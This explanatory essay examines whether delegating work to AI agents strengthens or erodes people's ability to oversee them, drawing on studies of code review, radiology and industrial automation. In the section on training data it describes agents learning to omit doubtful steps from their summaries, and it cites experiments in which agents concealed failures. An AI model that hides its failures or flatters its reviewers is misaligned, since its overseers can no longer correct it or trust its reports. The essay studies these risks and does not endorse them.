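# Does cheap automated execution raise or erode human oversight skill?

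## What overseeing an automated worker asks of a person

Human oversight of automation means that a person directs a machine's work, checks it, and steps in when it goes wrong. Pilots have done this with autopilots for decades, and doctors do it with software that reads scans. More recently it has become the daily work of many programmers, who hand tasks to AI agents, which are systems that work through many steps with little human direction. People who study this change disagree about how it affects those in charge. Some expect human judgment to become more valuable once a machine does the rest cheaply. Others expect people to lose the skill they need to check the work well, and a few think that skill no longer matters much.

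Suppose an online shop asks an agent to rewrite the code that pays refunds. Overnight, the agent does what would have taken a programmer a full day. It delivers 2,000 changed lines, a tidy summary, and a set of automated tests, all of which pass. The engineer responsible has twenty minutes to review the changes before the release, or 0.6 seconds per line. But when the payment company is slow to answer, the new code sends the refund request again without marking it as a repeat, so some customers will be refunded twice.

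To approve or refuse this sensibly, the engineer has to know what the shop wanted. That takes knowledge of the business more than of programming, and a product manager might have it too. But written instructions never contain all of it. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents and then asked them to draw how they supervise. One explained that a plan cannot capture everything the developer intends, that the agent fills some gaps by guessing, and that the developer only discovers the guesses at review.

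Then the engineer has to notice the fault without any clue on the screen. The tests pass because they simulate a payment company that always responds immediately. An engineer who has spent a weekend debugging a payment timeout will look for the repeated request. Others may still find it with a good checklist or a lucky question, but they seem less likely to. Next, the engineer has to trace the double payment to the missing marker rather than, say, to customers pressing the button twice. That requires understanding how the parts fit together, which programmers have traditionally learned by building them.

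The engineer can correct an agent's work by describing the problem and sending the agent back to fix it, which requires little beyond a clear diagnosis, or by writing the fix by hand, which requires all the skill of doing the job. Park and colleagues also studied online discussions among developers, and in a first sample of 30 threads they tagged 1,114 excerpts about supervising agents. Of these, 366 concerned review and only 40 concerned fixing things by hand. The counts measure discussion rather than hours worked, but they fit a job in which taking over has become rare.

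*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) observes that a coding agent's supervisor has to check both the finished code and the actions the agent takes while producing it. Overnight the refund agent may have run commands, deleted files or asked to read customer records. Agents often ask permission for such steps, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the "approval fatigue" that follows when people click through so many requests that they stop reading them.

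For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers worked. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They relied on reviewing its work afterwards, and they took shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had kept to it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent where they didn't know the technology. All of these shortcuts would let the double refund through. One developer, by contrast, read and approved every line. The researchers call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. It is hard to see what else the engineer could do with twenty minutes, or six-tenths of a second per line.

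### How much of the work agents do now

The refund case would be routine at the companies that build agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its production software as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August 2026, the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, in which an agent may produce far more or far less than a person would in eight hours.

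How often agents finish a task without help is a better guide to good work than lines of code or running time. OpenAI estimated that rate in a second report that November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so better agents may not explain the whole rise. Agents also succeeded unaided far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves finished models (25%).

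These success rates make agents hard to supervise. An agent that finishes about half its tasks alone may fail too rarely to keep people alert, but it fails too often to go unsupervised. Its odds of success also vary by type of task and from month to month, so people have to work out each time whether it can finish the task alone. Their help contributes to the agent's successes. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

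The volume of code has also grown at Meta. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites company figures showing that, over a year, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% and the typical human-submitted change roughly doubled in length. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell. Some changes get no human review, which is partly an old habit. The projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) merged, on average, 34.5% of agent-written changes and 30.5% of human-written ones without it.

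### Skill, and several ways to lack it

Execution is carrying out a task once someone has decided what they want, such as writing the refund code, reading the scan or flying the route. Judgment is deciding what to want, and whether a result is good enough to rely on. The shop's engineer exercises judgment when deciding that a double refund is serious enough to delay the release. OpenAI described a similar division in September, with agents taking on more of the coding and experiments while people set priorities and chose which results to pursue. The division isn't fixed, because agents already help people decide what they want. Some of the developers whose discussions Park and colleagues read had agents criticize their plans, or interview them until no detail was missing.

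Supervisory skill, which is narrower than judgment, is the ability to notice that an automated system has gone wrong, work out why, and correct it or take over. The engineer who finds the repeated refund request, traces it to the missing marker and gets it fixed is using this skill. It also differs from unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, nearly equates the two, because its test of oversight is whether the human could still do the job without the AI. That may be right, but it needs evidence, since an editor can spot a weak chapter in a novel that the editor could never have written.

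Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The World Economic Forum piece gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI. It raises the question of when that lawyer would stop sensing what a contract has strategically left out. A possible real case is an Anthropic engineer, mentioned in The Next Web, who had not written a line of code in five months. That long without practice could cause deskilling, but it is unknown whether the engineer has lost any skill.

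Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task from the start. Writers on medical training mostly apply the term to students. *AI In Dental Education*, for example, contrasts never-skilling during formative training with deskilling in experienced clinicians. The two groups overlap, because experienced professionals are still novices in some areas. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that doctors with long general experience may still meet a condition for which they have no mental template. Similarly, an experienced programmer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit."

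Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it against other evidence. Another of the 17 developers, recalling an agent's use of an unfamiliar software library, described the reaction as "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Bias is hard to separate from ignorance in that case, because the developer had little to check the answer against. It is clearer in the World Economic Forum piece's example of a radiologist who, after the hundredth scan that the software has read correctly, drifts from evaluating the image to confirming the software's reading. More training might help the programmer who never learned Go, but it would not obviously help the radiologist, who can still read a scan but has stopped doing so.

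### What judgment is worth, and how much of it there is

The debate over cheap execution tends to confuse how much an hour of good judgment is worth with how much good judgment people have. The two can move in opposite directions, so an answer to one question doesn't settle the other.

A reviewer's work can become more valuable even as the reviewer gets worse at it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer checks one change a day, 10% of changes are faulty, and the reviewer catches 80% of the faults. Over 100 days, the reviewer catches eight faulty changes and misses two. Agents then raise the flow to five changes a day with the same fault rate, and the reviewer, out of practice, catches only 50% of the faults. Over 100 days, the reviewer now catches 25 faulty changes and misses 25. That is about three times as many caught as before, so an employer has good reason to pay more for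 the work. But with the old skill, the reviewer would have missed only ten, so lost skill accounts for 15 of the 25 misses.

If fewer people can review well, those who can will be paid more. So high pay for reviewers, or complaints that companies can't get enough review done, would be consistent with either a rise or a decline in reviewing skill.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which was sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, which is evidence about the value of review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. This is weak evidence about how much good judgment reviewers have, because confidence is a poor measure of skill and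 the survey doesn't show whether these people used to understand more. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) also found a heavier burden on reviewers at a large software company, along with a shift in their role toward design and intent. The heavier burden makes good reviewers more useful but doesn't improve anyone's reviewing skill.

### Three positions and what divides them

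The optimistic position is that when execution becomes cheap, judgment becomes the scarce resource and people who have it gain. The software engineer Addy Osmani takes this view in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), which calls review "the most leveraged skill in software right now." The pessimistic position is that supervising a machine erodes the skill that supervision needs. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer," an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The dismissive position is that people need not keep the skill, because machines can do the checking too. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of human code review, faster and at a larger scale.

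The optimists and the pessimists can both be right, since the optimists are mainly talking about how valuable judgment is and the pessimists about how much of it will remain. The dismissive position is harder to combine with either. Its defenders can accept that people are losing skill and still say it doesn't matter, as long as the agents check well enough. For everyone who thinks people will still have to catch some of the errors, the dispute depends on four questions about people.

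The pessimists' argument depends first on whether unused skill decays, and how fast. If a programmer who has written no code for a year can still diagnose faults as well as before, the argument fails, at least for people who are already trained. It might still hold for beginners, who have no skill to preserve.

Reviewing work may not require the skill to do it. Programmers could forget how to write a refund system and still recognize a bad one. In that case, a decline in unaided performance would be a real loss but would not weaken oversight. If both skills depend on the same underlying abilities, however, every study that finds weaker unaided work is also a reason to worry about review.

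High pay for good reviewers should draw people into the trade, but only if they have some way to become good reviewers. The usual way has been years of the junior work that agents now do. An employer who trains a beginner also pays for the training now, while the benefit may go to a rival who hires that person five years later.

Regular practice may help people keep the skills they need to oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organizations plant known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. If a few hours of such practice a month are enough, a company can budget for it as a modest expense. If supervisors need nearly full-time practice to stay good at the job, the company gives back much of the time that the agents saved.

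## The case that cheap execution makes human judgment more valuable

The optimists' argument starts from an ordinary rule of economics. When something becomes cheap, people use more of it, and they also want more of its complements, the things they use along with it. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) illustrates the rule with photography. Computers made arithmetic cheap, and cameras became digital. Demand then rose for the parts and software of digital cameras, which are complements to arithmetic, and fell for film chemicals, because arithmetic had become a substitute for them.

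Three economists at the University of Toronto described AI as a source of cheap prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information, such as which disease a patient has. They argued that judgment complements prediction. If diagnosis becomes cheap, doctors will test more people and find more diseases early enough to treat. Somebody then has to decide whether to treat each patient, considering the patient's age, family and feelings about side effects. Skill at weighing these options therefore becomes more valuable as skill at diagnosis loses value.

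### A small decision, worked through

Three years later, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They define judgment narrowly, as working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation that might arise. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. Prediction gives the bank the odds that the payment is fraudulent. Judgment is working out how much the bank loses if it turns away an honest customer, and how much it loses if it lets a thief through.

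To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a patient has one of two equally likely conditions. Leaving the patient alone is worth 5 points. An operation is worth 10 points if it suits the patient and 0 if it doesn't. Whether it suits them depends on their condition and on what they care about. Before anyone has thought it through, there is a 40% chance, for each condition separately, that the operation would suit the patient.

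A doctor with neither a diagnosis nor judgment leaves the patient alone, because operating is worth only 4 points on average. A diagnosis alone changes nothing, since the doctor still doesn't know whether the operation suits that condition. Judgment alone helps a little. The doctor knows which conditions the operation suits but not which one the patient has, so operating is clearly better only if it suits both, which has a 16% chance. With a diagnosis as well, the doctor operates whenever the operation suits the condition the patient really has, which has a 40% chance. The average results are:

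| | No diagnosis | Perfect diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Judgment | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Judgment adds 0.8 points without the diagnosis and 2.0 points with it. A hospital that installs a perfect diagnostic machine should therefore be willing to pay two and a half times as much for judgment as before.

The table leaves out the time judgment takes. The full model includes it, and with other numbers the result can reverse. If judgment is so quick that a doctor without the machine would think through both conditions, further improvements in judgment are worth more without the machine, because a doctor with it only needs to think about one condition.

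Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers it for others. Gans (2017) explained the difference in a set of slides. Without good predictions people play safe, so judgment is useful when they discover an unexpected benefit in the risky option. With good predictions they take the risky option more often, and judgment becomes useful for discovering a hidden drawback. This favors people who oversee agents. If a shop releases whatever its agents deliver unless somebody objects, an engineer who can spot a double refund becomes more valuable.

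This argument assumes that only people can exercise judgment, as the economists state. One reader of the 2016 article objected that a machine that can predict what people would decide could adopt that decision. Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that competent-looking judgment is already almost free.

### From prediction to doing the work

Agents do much more than predict. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) extended the argument to tools that help carry out work, from design software to generative AI. In the simplest version of their model, a worker improves a product round by round and stops when they see nothing else to improve. Judgment is their term for the ability to see the next improvement. A worker with a 50% chance of seeing one in each round makes one improvement on average, while a worker with a 90%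 chance makes nine. If a tool makes each improvement worth one point more, the first worker gains one point on average and the second gains nine.

Reviewing an agent's code is closer to what they call payoff judgment, which includes recognizing whether a result does the job. Their conclusion is weaker here. In the model, people put in less effort once they have the tool. If effort falls so much that the work succeeds less often, the tool is worth less to people with good payoff judgment than to those with poor judgment. So the case is least secure for checking, the part that oversight depends on.

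Freed time may also improve the decisions people still make. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one botched task can spoil the whole job. Suppose a lawyer spends five hours reviewing documents and five on strategy, and does each task half as well as ten hours would allow. The result is a half times a half, or a quarter of the best possible. If a machine takes over the documents and reviews them only as well as the lawyer did, the lawyer can spend all ten hours on strategy, and the result doubles to a half. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans and can spend longer piecing together a diagnosis.

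This requires more attention from the lawyer but no new skill. But employers have to let workers use the freed time this way, and they may prefer to increase the volume of work instead, as the growth in code changes at Meta suggests.

Engineers and doctors who defend the value of judgment tend to stress how much knowledge it takes. According to the software newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, telling whether AI-written code is correct and secure requires an understanding of algorithms, hardware and distributed systems that takes years to build. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that experts have always benefited from automation, and that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognize the machine's mistakes. If they are right, the judgment that gains value depends on deep knowledge of the work, and the economists' models don't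 cover how people will acquire that knowledge.

### Whether more decisions make better judges

A separate claim is that people's judgment will improve, because those freed from routine work will make more decisions and see more outcomes. This doesn't follow from the argument about complements. In the 2019 model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that people forget what they worked out for a decision once they have made it, so nobody gains experience. The economists report that most of their results hold without this assumption, but those results concern the value of judgment and don't show that anyone learns faster.

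Still, the claim is plausible. A programmer who takes two weeks to build a feature can choose one, release it and see how customers respond about 25 times a year. With agents doing the building, the same programmer might do this 250 times. If judgment comes mainly from making choices and seeing the results, the programmer could learn as much in one year as in ten before. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make a similar assumption in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, where people can learn what an action is worth only by experiencing the situation. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect AI-driven practice to help people master skills faster, though they also fear that apprenticeships will collapse.

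The programmer can learn from the 250 decisions only by seeing how each one turned out and connecting the outcome to the choice. The double refund might not be discovered until weeks after the release, and the accounts department may be the first to notice. The programmer also has to make the decisions personally, because someone who accepts whatever feature the agent proposes mostly learns how good the agent is at choosing features.

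People may also have learned judgment by doing the building themselves. Christopher Cotton, an economist at Queen's University in Canada, argues in Smith Business Insight's *When AI Agents Are Too Smart for Our Own Good* (2026) that people build judgment by struggling with problems and that AI lets them skip the struggle. The 2025 model predicts less effort per task, which is good for productivity but, if Cotton is right, bad for learning. The labor economist David Autor, in his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026), lists as an open question whether people can gain judgment without the grunt work. The evidence that optimists usually cite can't settle this question, because it concerns pay, jobs and working time.

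### Radiologists since Hinton's prediction

Radiology is the optimists' favorite example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that it was no longer worth training radiologists. Ten years later hospitals are short of them. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) puts the rise in demand at 26%. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarizes an article by Deena Mousa. In 2026 there were 1,241 posts in diagnostic radiology, and Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that applicants filled 97.6% of them.

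Pay has risen too. Mousa gives an average of $520,000 for 2025, 48% more than in 2015. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $571,000 for the same year. If the 48% isn't adjusted for inflation, much of the increase reflects higher prices.

These figures refute Hinton's forecast, but they are weak evidence that cheap prediction raised the value of judgment, partly because of timing. Mousa reported in 2025 that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, while Dans writes that nearly all of them now use it daily. Even if both are right, most of the pay rise came before most radiologists had the tools, and AI can hardly have made judgment more valuable in hospitals that weren't using it.

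Demand for radiologists also has many other causes. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) points to an aging population, since older people have scans at least twice as often as others, and to doctors who order scans for fear of being sued. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*, from the professional society for radiology, adds early retirements and a lack of federal money for training posts. A 1997 law froze the number of training posts Medicare funds, and Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent* reports that when Congress added more, only six of the first 200 went to diagnostic radiology. Hinton's prediction may have raised radiologists' pay by scaring students away from the field, though applications had already hit a 25-year low in 2015.

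Inside Story, also drawing on Mousa, notes that regulators and health insurers sometimes insist on a human radiologist. That also raises demand for licensed radiologists, whether or not their judgment adds anything to the software's.

Gans accepts that regulation is one cause but replies that people still have to choose the right AI model and know what to ask it. There is also some direct evidence that these tools create work for experts. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort its true findings from the false ones. This fits the theory better than the salary figures do, because the software's output creates the need for judgment.

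Even if judgment becomes more valuable, radiologists' pay might not reflect it. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists are the best people to exercise that judgment. It could move to the physician who treats the patient, or to a new specialist who combines radiology with pathology.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Science offers more direct evidence, because researchers have asked scientists what now delays their work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that those who reported a net time saving gained just under seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research.

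Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

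As the theory predicts, once ideas and analysis became easy to produce, whatever people need alongside them became the constraint. But much of what they need is laboratory capacity. In an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that in the physical sciences, checking a model's output often means running the experiment. A second microscope might relieve that bottleneck as effectively as a scientist with better judgment.

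Judgment matters more in choosing which ideas to test. Codreanu expects expert judgment to stay necessary in the short and medium term, but also expects AI to help rank the hypotheses. The study didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were, so it is unclear how much skill choosing them takes. About half the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which doesn't suggest that they are choosing better. The researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI.

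OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. These messages record what scientists did, which is more reliable than what they recall. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. So experts step in more where their knowledge matters, although a follow-up message doesn't show that they found a real error.

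### What employers pay for skill and experience

Wider evidence on pay is mixed. Nielsen's *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity* reports on 2.26 million freelance contracts. In the job categories most exposed to AI, employers now give 7.8% less weight to workers' skills and experience, and the pay premium for highly skilled workers is shrinking. Nielsen still advises people to sell their judgment, and expects AI agents to widen the gaps between workers again.

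Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a tool that does the work could narrow differences in pay at first, because it helps the least skilled workers most. As the tool improves, differences in opportunity judgment would start to matter most, and the pay gaps would widen again. They cite an experiment at a university debating competition, in which weaker debaters with an AI tool made clearer arguments, while stronger ones improved in areas such as rhetoric and refutation. They interpret this as the tool replacing skill at execution and amplifying judgment. That interpretation is reasonable, but the theory fits both a shrinking premium for skill and a growing one. Testing it would require predicting in advance when the premium should start to grow.

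Higher pay also doesn't mean that more people will exercise judgment. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the effect on wages and employment depends on whether machines take over the expert or the inexpert parts of a job. Gans illustrates their argument with an accounting clerk whose software does the routine bookkeeping. The clerk is left with the difficult cases, which fewer people can handle, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the difficult cases instead, more people can do the job and wages can fall.

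Cotton expects expertise to become more valuable as it becomes rarer, so even a clear rise in pay would not reassure the pessimists. The optimists can reply that they predicted only the price of judgment. In 2016 Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb wrote that the pace at which managers should invest in judgment would depend on how fast the technology arrived, so they did not assume that the supply would grow without investment.

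## The case that supervising a machine erodes the supervisor's skill

Pessimists doubt that enough people will keep good judgment. They argue that people learn to recognize a machine's mistakes by doing the work themselves, so each task they hand over leaves them a little worse at checking the next. The argument is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about automatically controlled industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

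### Bainbridge's operator

Bainbridge wrote that engineers who automate a plant may see its human operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out. The operator still has to do the tasks the engineers can't work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little help with them. The main ones are watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

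Operators who take over from an automated system need a sense of timing that Bainbridge argued people lose without practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing above and below the target. A veteran who has spent years only watching the controls may now perform like a beginner, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. The job is also harder than the one they used to do every day, because they take over only when something is already wrong.

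Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom lessons are a poor substitute. They also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. The engineer reviewing the refund code has only twenty minutes both to catch up and to check it.

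Watching the controls is hard, though it might seem to need less skill than operating them. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

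Even an alert operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when supervising a computer installed because it decides faster and better than a person. The operator can't check each decision, and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. It is hard to see how human judgment could be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the people then monitoring automated plants were relying on skills they had gained through years of manual work and that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have." If so, a company can learn little about the risk from its first years with automation. Most experienced programmers who supervise agents today learned to program before agents existed, so good results from them don't show that people trained alongside agents will do as well.

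The paper relies mostly on reasoning. Bainbridge cited studies of attention and of how experienced and inexperienced operators differ, but none that followed operators as their skill declined. The argument also depends on working conditions. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, so a programmer who can postpone a release is better placed than an operator who has seconds to react. Operators who deal with frequent alarms also get plenty of practice, and agents still fail often enough to give their supervisors similar practice. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which people rarely have to rescue, may need the greatest investment in training. On that reasoning, the danger of losing skill will grow as agents improve.

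### From control rooms to AI agents

Companies already depend heavily on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. They argue that heavy use of AI dulls critical skills, which makes people worse at oversight. They add that people disengage from the work because the agents rarely seem to need them, and that their careless approvals may then shape the next agents. The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this argument.

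Mitchell and colleagues cite two studies on the loss of skill. In the first, doctors accustomed to working with AI found fewer growths during colonoscopies without it. The second, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), followed 42 professionals for a year at a hospital group that had introduced software to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Planning became 15% faster, but a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and a specialist who used to draft three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two.

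By the ninth month, at least three of the staff who draft these plans said they had become slower at doing it by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI, they took longer than they used to. This exercise was too small and informal to show how large the loss was or how long it would last. A few colleagues kept in practice on their own, including one who made a plan without the AI every week.

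Staff opinions of such tools are weak evidence about skill, because people can like a tool that makes them worse or worry about one that doesn't. King's College London's *Healthcare professionals welcome AI in cancer treatment* describes radiotherapy professionals who were overwhelmingly positive about software that outlines healthy organs, because it took over routine first drafts and left judgment and correction to them. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

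Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that people then oversee less well comes partly from the interviews in which 17 developers described their shortcuts. The interviews show how developers review now, but not that they used to review better. Passi also helped write both the interview study and the cancer study, so the three papers are not independent.

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. They fixed only 28 of 71 such faults, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Those who considered themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

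Catching an agent's mistakes seems to depend on programming skill, so people who lost that skill would probably catch fewer of them. But the study compared only seven advanced programmers with six beginners, and a comparison between people can't show that anyone's skill declined. The participants improved, fixing 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Supervising an agent can evidently teach people to supervise, at least within one session and with quick feedback. The engineer who approves the double refund doesn't get that feedback.

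Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs of the disengagement that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative, and it concerns attention more than skill.

### When tired approvals become training data

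The last step in this process would affect the agents as well as the people. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. Suppose an agent can describe its plan in a candid summary that points out the doubtful steps, or in a smooth one that leaves them out. With either summary, alert reviewers ask about those steps and approve 70% of the plans. Tired reviewers approve 75% of the plans with a candid summary, which still prompts a few questions, and 95% with a smooth one. If developers count every approval as a success, the tired reviewers' approvals will train the agent to leave out the doubtful steps without improving its plans. The next version is then harder to scrutinize, even if nobody intended that.

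The numbers are invented, and the loop is an inference that Mitchell and colleagues call "potential." They cite research for parts of it, including findings that people prefer AI models that flatter them and that agents in experiments have concealed their failures. But this research doesn't show that approvals by tired reviewers have made any agent in actual use harder to review. The loop also depends on how much developers train on human approval. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift toward feedback from other AI models, and conclude that people can no longer be relied on to correct the training. The same shift would weaken the loop, unless the models giving the feedback had also been trained on tired people's approvals.

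### Faster machines, and imagined failures

The World Economic Forum's July 2026 essay on the "oversight paradox" argues that calculators took a generation to dull mental arithmetic, whereas AI now overtakes experts within months. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026, compared with about 65% for human experts. These scores show how fast machines improved, but not that people got worse. The essay's argument about law is stronger. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and such a law can ensure that somebody has the power to intervene but not that they know when to do so.

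The essay also claims that better AI can weaken oversight. That may be true without making the results worse. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. If a better agent makes 20 faulty changes and the reviewer, now out of practice, catches 30% of them, 14 get through. To show that the results get worse, pessimists would have to show that skill falls faster than the machines improve, or that the remaining faults do more damage.

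*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, August 2026) tried to map the risks of AI agents across many jobs. The researchers used a language model to generate 8,356 hypothetical scenarios of what could go wrong in 2,078 tasks from an American database of occupations. About 21% of the scenarios involved people losing abilities, and in 97% of those the agent was assisting a worker, not replacing one. In 1,420 scenarios, workers stopped questioning or checking the agent.

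These counts are of imagined scenarios, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates of how often such things happen. They also instructed the model to consider how people interact with agents, which may have made lost oversight a common answer. Forty-five workers rated samples of the scenarios for their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. That makes the map useful as a list of things to look for, but the ratings don't show that any of them has happened.

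A separate tradition uses the word deskilling for something employers do to workers. Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, draws on the Marxist economist Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that companies use technology to strip workers of skill and make them easier to control. Newport fears that programming will become a smaller, worse-paid occupation because managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code, which would let companies replace expert programmers with cheaper supervisors. Bainbridge thought nearly the opposite, that someone who takes over from a machine needs more skill than usual. If Bainbridge is right, those cheaper supervisors will not have the skill to take over when something breaks.

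### Will people adapt?

Using agents doesn't seem to be enough to teach people what to look for when they check the work. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who often handed work to agents were no better at catching hidden faults. This is evidence against the optimistic view that people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues also dispute that view. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiment is the stronger objection, because their argument shows that adapting will be harder but doesn't show that it will fail.

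One reader of Newport's essay asked whether programmers who use a modern language such as Python are deskilled because they no longer write assembly language, the low-level instructions their predecessors used. Another replied that people who use agents outsource all their thinking. That is too sweeping, but agents do differ from the software that translates a programming language into machine instructions. That software follows fixed rules, so programmers seldom need to check its output, whereas an agent fills gaps in its instructions by guessing, so somebody needs to check what it produces.

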